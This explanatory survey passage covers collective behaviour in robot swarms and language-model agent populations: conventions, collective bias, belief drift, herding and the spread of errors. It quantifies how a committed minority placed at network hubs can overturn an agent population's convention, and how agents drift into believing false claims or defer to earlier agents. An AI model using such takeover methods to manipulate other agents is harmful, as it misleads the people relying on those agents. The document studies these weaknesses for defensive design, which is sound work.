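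If robots run for eight hours on average before failing, the formula gives a reliability of 97% for ten robots, 89% for 20, and 51% for 40. The expected number of failures during one escape grows with *N*², because a larger swarm has more robots that can fail and takes longer to get away. It exceeds the number of failures the swarm can tolerate, which grows only with *N*, at about 33 robots. If the robots' average life rises to 24 hours, the largest swarm with 90% reliability grows from about 20 robots to about 70.

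The figures are uncertain, since the 90% requirement comes from trials with only ten robots and may not hold for larger swarms. The calculation also assumes that every failure is of the worst kind. But a single counterexample is enough to show that having many robots does not guarantee reliability. The problem applies to tasks that need robots to work together, and a stuck robot would matter much less if each robot could do the job alone.

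Bjerknes and Winfield conclude that large swarms need something like an immune system to detect and isolate faulty members. Another approach is to fix robots with gradual faults before they fail. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) reports that this worked at least as well as waiting for the failure in almost all cases tested.

### Robots that send false information

A robot that sends false readings can do more damage than one that gets stuck. In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023), 24 robots estimated what share of a floor's tiles were white. The right answer was 25%, but up to nine robots always reported 0%. With nine such robots, a plain average of the reports would be about 16%.

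The robots shared a blockchain, a ledger that no single member can rewrite, and had to spend tokens to submit an estimate. A program on the ledger rejected estimates that were too far from the rest and rewarded the robots whose estimates it accepted. Every robot also received a basic income of tokens, but at increasingly long intervals. Robots that kept sending false estimates therefore ran out of tokens and lost their influence. Even with nine Byzantine robots, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. In simulations with up to 120 robots, a quarter of them Byzantine, it stayed below 3 points.

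Nine Byzantine robots out of 24 is more than the one-third at which agreement becomes impossible without signed messages. The blockchain avoids that limit because the robots sign their messages, and it needs only a majority of them to agree on its contents. The Byzantine robots were also fairly easy to detect, since they sent false estimates but did not attack the ledger. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that smarter ones could evade their program.

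The method can also penalize honest robots. In one run, two of them sent poor estimates early and earned much less than the others from then on. This would be a serious drawback in a changing environment, where the first robot to notice a change looks like a faulty one. Strobel and colleagues suggest that a more sophisticated program could discard old estimates or detect changes.

### What is different about language models

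Much of this mathematics is hard to apply to language-model agents. A Kilobot's designer knows the rule it follows, and can therefore calculate how likely it is to switch and formally check some properties of a swarm. Nobody can write down a similar rule for an agent that reads two arguments about supplier B. Researchers can measure how often a given model switches and use that rate in a mean-field equation, but they may have to measure it again for a new model or prompt.

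Kilobots also send messages of at most nine bytes, and under the voter rule a robot is equally likely to copy any message it receives. Language-model agents send whole arguments, so one persuasive agent could win over many others. They also often read everything the group has written, the arrangement that kept Kilobots from adapting.

Probably the most important difference between robot swarms and groups of language models is that robots' sensor errors are largely independent, so they tend to cancel as the swarm grows. Language models share some mistakes, and adding agents does not cancel those.

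Direct tests of language models on swarm tasks are still limited. *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (2025) introduced SwarmBench, in which agents on a grid see only the squares around them and can message only nearby agents. They have to hunt, forage, flock, synchronize and move objects together. The models tested showed some basic coordination but had trouble planning ahead and adapting their strategy, though newer models may do better.

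Computing time is another obstacle. In *LLM-Powered Swarms*, Rahman, Schranz and Hayat (2025) rebuilt Boids, a classic simulation of flocking birds, with language-model agents, and it took about 300 times as much computing time as the original. *LLM-Foraging* (2026) describes a design that needs less computation, in which robots follow an ordinary foraging program and consult a language model at only three points: after dropping off an item, after a long search without success, and on arriving in the central zone. Most of each robot's behavior still follows known rules, so engineers can concentrate their testing on those three decisions.

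## Shared conventions in large populations of language models

Some group decisions have no right answer. It makes no difference whether a country drives on the left or the right, as long as everyone does the same. A convention is an arbitrary habit that a whole group shares, and agents need conventions too. If the company's five agents file their notes on supplier B under five different names, none of them will find the others' work.

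Robot swarms face the same problem when two sites are equally good. Small quirks in how each agent responds to the others can determine the outcome in a large population of language models.

### The naming game, turn by turn

The usual experiment is the naming game, which grew out of work by Luc Steels in 1995. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) describes the classical version, in which every agent starts with an empty list of words. A program picks a speaker and a listener at random. The speaker says a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener already has that word, both agents delete all their other words. Otherwise, the listener adds it. The lists grow, then shrink, and the population quickly settles on one word. The total number of conversations this takes is proportional to N^(3/2), where N is the number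 of agents, so a population 100 times larger needs ten times as many conversations per agent.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, adapted the game for 24 language-model agents. Each turn runs as follows:

1. A program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice.
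3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent learns what the other chose and adds the result to its memory, which holds its last five meetings.

Each agent is told to maximize its own points. Its instructions don't mention a population, and it earns nothing for agreement beyond its pair. But with each of the four models tested, the population came to use a single letter. With three of the models, this happened within 15 rounds, where a round contains as many meetings as there are agents. Populations of 200 agents also agreed on one letter, as did populations that could choose any letter of the alphabet.

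Some letters became the convention much more often than others, and the favorites differed between models. This is more surprising than the agreement itself because, as *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out, researchers already knew that rewards for matching produce conventions.

### A preference that appears after a few meetings

Collective bias is a group's tendency to favour an option more than its members do on their own. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced how it arises in agents built on Llama 3.1 70B that chose between the letters Q and M. With an empty memory, an agent picked M 50.8% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. After one meeting, it nearly always kept its letter if it had matched its partner's and switched if it had not, and its choices were still about even overall. At the third meeting, it picked M 56% of the time.

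Much of the imbalance comes from agents that have failed twice. An agent that plays M and meets Q, then plays Q and meets M, chooses M next 85% of the time. If agents treated the letters alike, one that played Q and met M, then played M and met Q, would choose Q next 85% of the time, but it does so only 45% of the time. M therefore gains a small lead, which grows as other agents meet M more often.

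The asymmetry is in the model itself, so in that sense the group doesn't create it. But asking an agent for its preference once, with no history, can't reveal it.

### Groups that are too large to agree

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) used a different setup, in which large groups may never agree. Each agent was given one of two opinions at random, with no reason to prefer either. At each step, one agent read a list of all the other agents' current opinions and chose again. With 50 agents, groups built on Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agreed in all 20 runs, while groups built on Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

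Let *m* be the share of agents that hold the first opinion minus the share that hold the second. If 30 of 50 agents hold the first, *m* is 0.2. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the chance that an agent chose the first opinion was close to

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force, because it measures how strongly agents follow the majority. When *m* is 0.2, an agent picks the leading opinion 50% of the time if β = 0, 60% if β = 1, and 77% if β = 3.

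If β is below 1, neither opinion keeps a lead. Full agreement requires a higher β, because even in a unanimous group each agent picks the other opinion with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)). To keep the expected number of such agents below about one in a group of N, β must exceed roughly (ln N)/2, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

For most models, β also fell as the group grew. Each of these models therefore had a critical size beyond which agreement was practically impossible. This was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no limit up to 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. The critical size rose roughly exponentially with a model's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU, so more capable models could agree in much larger groups. All these models are more than two years old, and current ones may have far higher limits.

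De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with the limit of roughly 200 people that anthropologists give for informal human groups. The comparison is loose, since people don't receive a written list of everyone's opinion before deciding.

### Turning a model into a table of probabilities

Flint and colleagues, a later team with the same first author as the letter experiment, could replace live agents with a stored table because their game has only two words. A meeting can then go four ways, depending on what each agent says. An agent that remembers up to five meetings can have 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different histories, which is few enough to test them all. The method, called policy extraction, works like this:

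1. The researchers write out the prompt that an agent would see for each history.
2. They run the model to the point where it names its word. The prompt asks for the answer first and the reason afterwards, so this point is easy to find.
3. They read the model's scores for the two words, ignore all other tokens, and convert the scores into probabilities.
4. They store the probabilities in a table. Each simulated agent looks up its own history and draws a word at random with those probabilities.

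A simulated meeting then needs no call to the model. The simulations ranged in size from two agents to a million, according to Quadir's summary for City St George's, University of London.

To check the table, Flint and colleagues collected 1,000 live answers from Phi-4 for each of 64 histories of three meetings. The live answers differed significantly from the table for four histories, about as many as chance would produce. In three combinations of model and word pair, live populations also chose each word about as often as simulated populations did.

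The shortcut stops working when agents can say more. With ten words instead of two, a meeting has 100 possible outcomes, and a series of five meetings has ten billion. Flint and colleagues ran a smaller test in which agents gave short reasons for their choices, and collective bias still appeared and grew with population size.

The table uses only the answers of one model run alone, yet it reproduces how groups behave. Testing single agents can therefore predict collective bias, if the tests cover the histories the agents will later have.

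### Amplifying, creating and reversing a preference

Flint and colleagues ran 24-agent populations 1,000 times for each of 11 word pairs and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. Interaction sometimes amplified an existing preference, so that agents that leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" settled on "Mexican" more often than their first choices would suggest. It sometimes created a preference, as when neutral GPT-4o agents tended towards "African" over "White". It also sometimes reversed one, as when Llama agents that individually preferred "straight" settled on "gay".

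The textbook naming game, in which each agent has a fixed preference, produces only amplification. The other two effects require agents whose preferences depend on their history. These effects also vary between models, and agents' first choices don't predict how. Single agents choosing between "her" and "his" had nearly the same preference in all four models, but QwQ and Phi-4 populations settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his".

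These word pairs come from a benchmark of social stereotypes, but the agents saw only the two words, without any sentence around them, so a population settling on "African" does not show that the agents hold a view about Africans. Bias here means only that the group's choice differs from what its members' first choices would predict.

### Why large populations always pick the same word

Recall that GPT-4o populations settled on "African" over "White" in 60% of runs with 3 agents, 98% with 100 and every run with 1,000. (The preprint gave 62.6% for the smallest group.)

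With three agents, one or two lucky matches fill most of the group's memory, and the agents settle on the word that matched. Since their first choices are about even, the result is close to a coin toss. With 100 agents, early accidents mostly cancel out, so the agents' uneven response to mixed histories has time to take effect. With 1,000 agents, chance is too weak to change the result, and every run follows nearly the same path.

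The mean-field equations for robot swarms track the share of robots on each side, whereas Flint and colleagues' version tracks the share of agents with each of the 1,365 histories. Because all agents start with an empty memory, an infinitely large population can follow only one path and always reaches the same word.

The team calculated that a large GPT-4o population already using "White" would keep using it after a small disturbance, although a population starting from scratch never settles on it. In Llama populations, a small disturbance would break up agreement on "White".

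The group size at which outcomes become deterministic is two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White". A developer who tests one group size could easily miss a bias that appears at another. *In Search of Machine Normativity* argues that above that deterministic threshold the shared word no longer counts as a norm, because reruns from the same start always produce the same word.

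A few populations never settle on one word. Large Llama populations kept using both words when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more", although small ones agreed on one.

These results differ from those of De Marzo and colleagues, whose GPT-4o groups stopped agreeing at about 80 agents. The difference probably comes from what the agents read. In the naming game, an agent sees only its last five meetings, however large the population is. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, an agent sees a list that grows with every added agent, and it gets no reward for matching others. The number of agents that can agree therefore depends on more than the model.

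### Overturning an established convention

A committed minority is a set of agents that always promote one option. In the naming game, an ordinary agent loses points each time its choice doesn't match a committed agent's, which gives it a reason to switch. The whole population adopts the minority's option once the share of committed agents exceeds a threshold called the critical mass.

A simple example shows why the change is so abrupt. Suppose each ordinary agent uses whichever word most of its last five partners used. If 15% of the population is committed to a new word, only about 6% of the other agents use it at any moment, because few of them hear it from at least three of their last five partners. If 18% is committed, the agents that switch expose enough others to the new word for it to take over. The tipping point in this example is about 16.5%.

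Experiments with people have put the critical mass, the share of committed members needed to overturn a convention, at about 25%. Flint Ashery and colleagues found a much wider range for language models, from 2% for Llama 3 70B (one agent in a population of 48) to 67% for Llama 2 70B. The more popular a word was in ordinary runs, the more committed agents it took to displace it. Some Llama 3.1 populations that started out agreeing on the less popular word abandoned it without any committed agents.

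Newer results vary just as much. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested 12 models in groups of 24 and could estimate a critical mass, the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention, for seven. It was 20% for two models and 30% or more for the other five, so none fell within the human range of 21–25%. In two other models, no tested share of committed agents overturned the convention. Experiments with people are therefore a poor guide to how easily someone could take over a population of agents.

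### What the network changes

In all these naming games, any agent could meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, reused the stored tables for the same four models and 11 word pairs, but placed 1,000 to 100,000 simulated agents on networks where each could meet only its neighbors. In one network, every agent had exactly four neighbors. Another was scale-free, with hubs that had up to 100 neighbors, and a third was in between. They compared these networks with a fully connected population.

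In 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In one, 10,000 agents chose between "she" and "he". Fully connected populations always settled on "she", while populations with four neighbors per agent chose "he" in 95% of runs. The reversal became more complete as the population grew, so small population size doesn't explain it.

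Speed changed much more. With four neighbors each, populations of 10,000 QwQ agents took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to agree as fully connected ones, depending on the word pair. With 16 neighbors, most of the delay disappeared, and no QwQ pair took more than 1.8 times as long. GPT-4o and Phi-4 followed the same pattern, but Llama did not, and for three of its word pairs the pattern was reversed.

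Agents in sparse networks are slow to agree, partly because the same neighbors keep meeting and settle on local words that conflict with those used elsewhere. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled every agent's neighbors before each meeting, agreement typically came 14% sooner, and 45% sooner in the ten slowest cases. But keeping the same neighbors can also help agents agree. Fully connected Llama populations never agreed on "young" or "old", but they agreed in every run when each agent had four fixed neighbors. They failed again when the researchers reshuffled the neighbors.

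Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, found that local agreement kept agents from reaching a shared convention. They ran 16 agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, each with three neighbors and a choice of ten letters. In networks made up of tight clusters, paired agents chose the same letter in about 90% of late meetings, but the groups often still used several letters because different clusters had settled on different ones. Agents that linked two clusters matched their partners least often.

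In every type of network, more competing letters remained in use when agents remembered ten meetings than when they remembered two. The runs lasted only 100 rounds, while Passaro and colleagues allowed up to 100,000, so some of these divided groups might have agreed eventually. That may still be too slow for a company that needs its agents to use one name for a file by the end of the day.

### Why hubs are the cheapest place to attack

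Passaro and colleagues also measured how many committed agents it took to overturn an established word. In populations of 10,000 on the network with hubs, the median critical mass was 2.6% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16.0% when they were placed at random, and 34.9% when they occupied the positions with the fewest links. An attacker who could choose the hubs would need about 260 agents, compared with about 1,600 placed at random.

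The likely reason is that hubs take part in more meetings. The best-connected 2.5% of agents had about 55 links each, compared with an average of 8.6, so they filled roughly 16% of the places in all meetings. A randomly placed 16% of agents would fill the same share, and the 34.9% with the fewest links filled between 16% and 18%. On these figures, the committed agents' share of places matters, rather than their number. The calculation is rough because each median combines very different models and words.

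The next table shows the median critical mass when committed agents were at random positions. The strong word in each pair is the one a fully connected population normally settles on.

| Model | Strong word, fully connected | Strong word, four neighbors | Weak word, fully connected | Weak word, four neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |
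| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Testing a convention on a fully connected population would make it look safer than it would be on a sparse network for GPT-4o and Phi-4, but less safe for Llama's strong words. Between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to overturn Llama's weak word in six of nine word pairs.

### Opinion averaging and belief drift

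Agents also exchange claims that are true or false. The classical theory of how such beliefs spread is opinion averaging, which Morris DeGroot set out in 1974. Each agent holds a belief *x* between 0 and 1, which is the probability it gives to the claim. When it hears from an agent with belief *y*, it moves part of the way there:

x′ = x + w(y − x), with w between 0 and 1

Suppose one agent assigns a claim a probability of 30%, another assigns it 70%, and each moves halfway toward the other's belief (*w* = 0.5). After one exchange, both are at 50%, which lies between their old beliefs and leaves their average unchanged. The weight *w* depends on who is speaking, not on how they word their message. If neighbors give each other equal weight, a connected group ends up at its starting average, and the network's structure affects only how long that takes.

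In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar tested these assumptions on eight small models. Each model read a conversation containing its own earlier probability for a claim, followed by another participant's estimate. It then gave a new probability. The 45 claims were divided equally among true statements, common myths and open questions. Dhayalkar used seven starting probabilities, seven estimates from the other participant and four ways of phrasing those estimates, which with some controls made 73,080 measurements.

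All three assumptions failed. Depending on the model, 22–68% of new beliefs fell outside the range of the two old ones. This was partly because the model tended to change its answer whenever someone asked again, but 4–38% of updates left the range in the opposite direction to that tendency. When the two beliefs were far apart, models moved away from the other participant 5–24% of the time. A typical exchange also shifted the pair's average belief by 7 to 25 points, although the theory predicts no change.

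If each round raises a group's average belief by only two percentage points, a group that starts at 30% still reaches 90% after 30 rounds. If the shift is always upwards, the starting belief affects only how long the group takes to become certain.

Dhayalkar then simulated populations of 10,000 agents for 30 rounds, using the measured responses in place of live models. Populations based on four of the eight models ended up believing false claims: Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 4 billion. Live groups of 12 agents finished at 73% belief in false claims with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 79% with Gemma 3. The smallest Qwen model tended to agree whether or not a claim was true. One exchange raised its average belief by 25 points on false claims and 23 points on true ones.

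Constant upward drift explains only two of these four cases. On average, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 shifted slightly downwards on false claims, yet 83% and 88% of their simulated runs ended in false belief. A plausible reason is that the averages give equal weight to all 15 myths and every combination of beliefs, while the population tests used only two myths (that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and that humans use 10% of their brains) and the agents' beliefs were not spread evenly over the range. A developer who checks only a model's average drift could miss a false claim that a group would come to believe.

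The other four models rejected the false claims. Qwen2.5-3B did so partly because it became more doubtful about everything, including a true claim. It rejected false claims that the 7-billion-parameter version accepted, so a larger model was not always safer. Current frontier models are much larger than any of these and may behave differently.

The network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in final beliefs. In the live groups, changing the network moved the final belief in false claims by at most 11 points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82. The phrasing of messages also had a large effect. Simulated Qwen2.5-3B populations ended at an average belief of 30% when agents sounded certain and 61% when they sounded unsure, even though the estimates they exchanged started from the same values and followed the same rules.

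### How far the two network studies disagree

The titles of the two papers suggest opposite conclusions, but the experiments measured different things.

| | Passaro and colleagues | Dhayalkar |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose the same word as a partner | Estimate the probability that a claim is true |
| Reward for agreeing | Yes | No |
| Models | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B, Phi-4 | Eight models with 0.5–9 billion parameters |
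| Agents | 1,000 to 100,000 simulated | 12 live, 10,000 simulated |
| Longest run | 100,000 rounds | 8 rounds live, 30 simulated |
| Main outcomes | Winning word, time to agree, critical mass | Final average belief, whether beliefs converge |

The two studies largely agree that the network seldom decides which option wins and that the model matters much more. Passaro and colleagues also measured speed and the effect of placing committed agents at hubs, and the network made a large difference to both. Dhayalkar's title is therefore broader than his evidence, which mainly concerns where beliefs end up.

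The studies differ more clearly on committed agents. Dhayalkar had up to 10% of each population hold a fixed belief of 95%. This moved the final average by at most 15 points but often prevented agreement. In Llama populations, the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 100% to zero. In the naming game, by contrast, a large enough committed minority wins everyone over.

Part of the explanation may be that 10% is too few, since committed agents placed at random on the network with hubs typically needed 16%. The tasks also give agents different incentives to change their answers. An agent in the naming game loses points until it matches its partners, while an agent that doubts a claim about the Great Wall loses nothing by continuing to doubt it. A company should therefore expect a stubborn agent to have more influence over what other agents call a file than over whether they believe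 supplier B's price includes freight.

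## Herding and the spread of errors from agent to agent

Agents in the naming game copy one another because matching earns points. Agents may also copy when matching earns nothing, because another agent's choice can be evidence about which option is better. Copying for this reason is often sensible for each agent, but it can lead the whole group to the wrong choice.

### How an information cascade starts

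An information cascade begins when agents do best by ignoring their own information and following earlier choices. Abhijit Banerjee published a model of this in 1992, and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch independently published another that year.

Suppose the company's agents choose between suppliers A and B, and B is better. Each agent forms a private impression of the bids that is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The agents choose in turn, and each sees the earlier choices but not the reasons for them. When the evidence is evenly balanced, an agent follows its own impression, which is the rule that Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017) use in *How fragile are information cascades?*

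1. Agent 1 follows its own impression.
2. Agent 2 can tell from this what agent 1's impression was. If its own is the same, it makes the same choice. If not, the evidence is balanced and it follows its own. Either way, its choice reveals its impression.
3. If agents 1 and 2 chose the same supplier, agent 3 has two impressions in favor of that supplier and at most one against, so it follows them whatever its own impression is. Its choice therefore tells agent 4 nothing new. Agent 4 is in the same position as agent 3, and so is everyone after it.
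4. If agents 1 and 2 disagreed, their impressions cancel out, and agent 3 starts afresh as agent 1 did.

Two agents in a row are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Otherwise the process starts again. The group therefore locks onto the wrong supplier with probability

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) = 15.5%

After ten agents have chosen, about 99% of groups have settled on a choice that every later agent repeats. The group is right 84.5% of the time, whether it has 20 members or 20,000. Five agents with equally accurate impressions would do almost as well by voting independently (83.7%), and 11 would do better (92.2%).

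The tie-breaking rule considerably affects how often the group errs. In the 1992 model of Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, an agent with balanced evidence tosses a coin. Agent 2 therefore sometimes copies agent 1 by chance, and later agents mistake this for a second opinion. Under this rule, the group locks onto the wrong option 24.7% of the time, as calculated with the formula in Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues' survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021).

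Cascades generally depend on agents having only a few choices. If each agent could report exactly how likely it thinks B is to be better, its report would reflect even small differences in its impression, and later agents could keep learning. Banerjee's model is an exception because its agents can choose any point on a line but are rewarded only for choosing exactly the right one. Copying an earlier choice exactly is therefore better than choosing a point close to it.

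### What can break or prevent a cascade

The thousandth agent in a cascade has no better evidence than the third. If the agents could see one another's impressions as well as their choices, a large group would almost certainly find the better supplier. The outcome also depends on the order in which the agents choose. If the first four impressions favor A, A, B and B, everyone chooses A, but if the order is reversed, everyone chooses B.

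A cascade rests on so little evidence that a little more can break it. Suppose two impressions favored A and a hundred agents have followed by choosing A. If someone publishes one impression favoring B, an agent whose own impression also favors B has two impressions on each side and chooses B.

A slightly better-informed first agent can make the group less accurate. If agent 1 is right 71% of the time and the others 70%, agent 2 and everyone after it should follow agent 1 even when their own impressions differ. The group is then right 71% of the time, compared with 84.5% if every agent were right 70% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted from most junior to most senior, which limited the senior judges' influence. A company could have its most capable agent choose last.

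Another remedy is to have some agents ignore the others. Peres and colleagues proved that this can eventually correct any wrong cascade, even if nobody knows which agents are acting independently. It works best when such agents become steadily rarer. For impressions that are right 70% of the time, under their formula, the agent in position *t* ignores the others with probability of about 24/*t*, or always if *t* is below 24. That gives roughly 110 independent agents among the first 1,000, and 280 among the first million.

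### Recommending songs in parallel worlds

The 15.5% figure doesn't apply directly to language models, because their impressions are not independent and nobody knows exactly how they weigh other agents' choices. In their song experiment, Hashemi and colleagues instead measured how much visible counts changed agents' choices. They modeled the experiment on Music Lab, a 2006 study in which Salganik, Dodds and Watts had people sample and download unknown songs in separate online markets.

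Each agent received an age, a gender, a country and two favorite genres. It saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics, and decided whether to recommend each one. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran 17 worlds:

- In one independent world, 1,440 agents saw no information about others' recommendations.
- In eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents, each agent saw how many recommendations every song had, with the songs in random order.
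- In eight strong-influence worlds of 720 agents, the list also put the most recommended songs first.

The counts could affect both which songs an agent chose to read and whether it recommended them. A good song that no agent opened could not gain recommendations.

The researchers used two main measures. Divergence is how far the recommendations in a world depart from those in the independent world. If pᵢ is song *i*'s share of all recommendations in a world and qᵢ is its share in the independent world, then

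D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ), summed over all songs

Unpredictability is how much a song's share differs between two worlds of the same kind, averaged over all pairs of worlds and all songs:

U = average of |pᵢ(world j) − pᵢ(world k)|

A group can score high on divergence and zero on unpredictability. Suppose there are two songs, and each gets half the recommendations when agents choose independently. If one song gets 80% in all eight influence worlds, the divergence is 0.19 and the unpredictability is zero. If it gets 80% in four worlds and 20% in the other four, the divergence is still 0.19, but the unpredictability is 34 percentage points.

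Showing the counts raised both measures for every model. Averaged over the 13 models, unpredictability was 0.3 points in the independent worlds and 2.4 points under strong influence. With 48 songs, the average song's share is 2.1%, and unpredictability can't exceed 4.2 points, a maximum reached if no two worlds recommended any of the same songs.

### How the models compared with people

On average, the models diverged about nine times as much as the people in Music Lab under weak influence, and four times as much under strong influence. The five models that reason at length before answering herded much less than the other eight, which diverged 2.4 times as far under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Those eight were also more than twice as unpredictable as people. Three of the reasoning models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly more predictable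 than people under strong influence.

The next table shows how strongly the final popularity of songs correlated with their popularity in the independent world and with the recommendations of the first 30 agents. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match. In the columns for the first 30 agents, the later totals exclude those agents.

| Population | Weak influence: independent world | Weak influence: first 30 | Strong influence: independent world | Strong influence: first 30 |
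|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models (average) | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models (average) | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

With Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the first 30 agents almost completely determined what the next 690 recommended. Even when the first 30 agents' recommendations closely predict later ones, this doesn't always indicate herding, because early and late agents may like the same songs. Shared preferences may explain part of the result for the reasoning models, whose recommendations also stayed fairly close to those they made independently.

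People gradually corrected early accidents. In 15 of the 16 Music Lab worlds with visible counts, downloads followed the songs' independent popularity more closely in the second half than in the first. The language models did not do this reliably. Under strong influence, some of their worlds improved and others got worse, and the average change was close to zero. Hashemi and colleagues point out that the models might still correct early accidents in a longer run.

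The comparison with people is rough because people listened to songs and downloaded them, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. People also chose how many songs to sample, and they favored songs near the top of a list even when the order was random. The comparison between models is more reliable because they all did the same task.

Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced herding, and average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. A company could therefore reduce herding by having each agent examine more of the options before it chooses. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 did not reduce herding.

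### Whether more capable models herd less

In the song experiment, models with higher scores on a general index of capability herded less. Under strong influence, the rank correlation between a model's score and its divergence was −0.85, where −1 would mean that a more capable model always diverged less. Under weak influence it was −0.55, a borderline result that could be due to chance. Larger models did not always herd less, however. Within the Gemma 3 family, the 12-billion-parameter model stayed closer to its independent recommendations under strong influence than either the 4-billion or the 27-billion version.

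Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, claim that larger models defer to one another more. In their experiment, four agents considered 5,760 invented loan applications, one agent after another, and each read everything the earlier ones had written. The agents played a consumer advocate, a data scientist, a regulator and a risk manager. With Llama 3.2 3B, the agents agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. With models of 70 billion parameters or more, they agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected less than 0.1% of errors.

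Agents that agree are not necessarily deferring to each other, because they might have made the same decision separately. The song experiment used an independent world to tell these cases apart, but Bajaj and colleagues do not report how often each later agent would have decided differently without reading the others. They also don't define what counts as correcting an error.

Their other results are hard to reconcile with the claim. They tested the two Llama models with the roles in all 24 possible orders. The share of approved applications varied across orders by 59 percentage points with Llama 3.2 3B and by 22 points with Llama 3.1 70B, so order mattered less with the larger model.

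If the 70B agents nearly always agreed with the first agent, the first agent's approval rate must have varied by about 22 points depending on its role. Later agents would then have deferred substantially, giving up their own judgement on up to a fifth of applications. But Bajaj and colleagues also write that the roles' approval rates were much closer together when each worked alone. The first agent in a chain works alone, so in that case the order of roles could hardly have mattered.

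The song experiment is therefore better evidence, but it covers only agents that see counts. The loan agents read one another's arguments, and a more capable model may write more persuasive ones. Capable agents might pay little attention to popularity but still follow a well-argued mistake. The loan experiment also used older models without extended reasoning, the type that herded most in the song experiment.

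When the four loan agents decided separately, order no longer had an effect, as cascade theory would suggest. A fifth agent then read their reports and made the final decision. With Llama 3.2 3B, this agent approved 98% of applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores. Separate judgements help little if the agent that combines them ignores their differences.

### How a false statement spreads through joint work

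Each agent in the song experiment acted once, but agents that work together over several rounds build on one another's statements, so a false statement can end up in the finished work. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models the spread of a false statement as an infection. An agent counts as infected if its output repeats the statement or depends on it, for example by comparing total costs on the false premise that B's price includes freight.

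The infection rate β is the chance that an infected agent infects a given reader in one round. The correction rate δ is the chance that an infected agent drops the false statement in one round. If sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent *i* is infected in round *t*, then

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Π(1 − β sⱼ(t))], with the product over every agent j whose messages agent i reads

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of those agents passes on the false statement. If β is 0.2 and an agent reads the output of three infected agents, this chance is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%.

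While few agents are infected, these chances roughly add up, and in the long run the number of infections is multiplied each round by about

1 − δ + βρ(A)

Here *A* is a grid of numbers with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 everywhere else. Its spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how fast infections would multiply if every message passed on the false statement. If every agent reads exactly *d* others, ρ(A) is *d*. The error grows at first if the multiplier is greater than 1, which means

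βρ(A) > δ

In a ring where each agent reads its two neighbors, ρ(A) is 2 however many agents there are. In a fully connected group of *n* agents, each reads all the others, so ρ(A) is *n* − 1. In a star, an infected center can infect *n* − 1 outer agents in one round, and each of those can infect the center in the next. Infections can therefore multiply by up to *n* − 1 every two rounds, which averages to √(*n* − 1) per round, so ρ(A) is √(*n* − 1).

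The table gives βρ(A) for an infection rate of 0.1. If the correction rate is 0.5, the error grows wherever βρ(A) is above 0.5.

| Layout | ρ(A) | 5 agents | 10 agents | 50 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Star | √(n − 1) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
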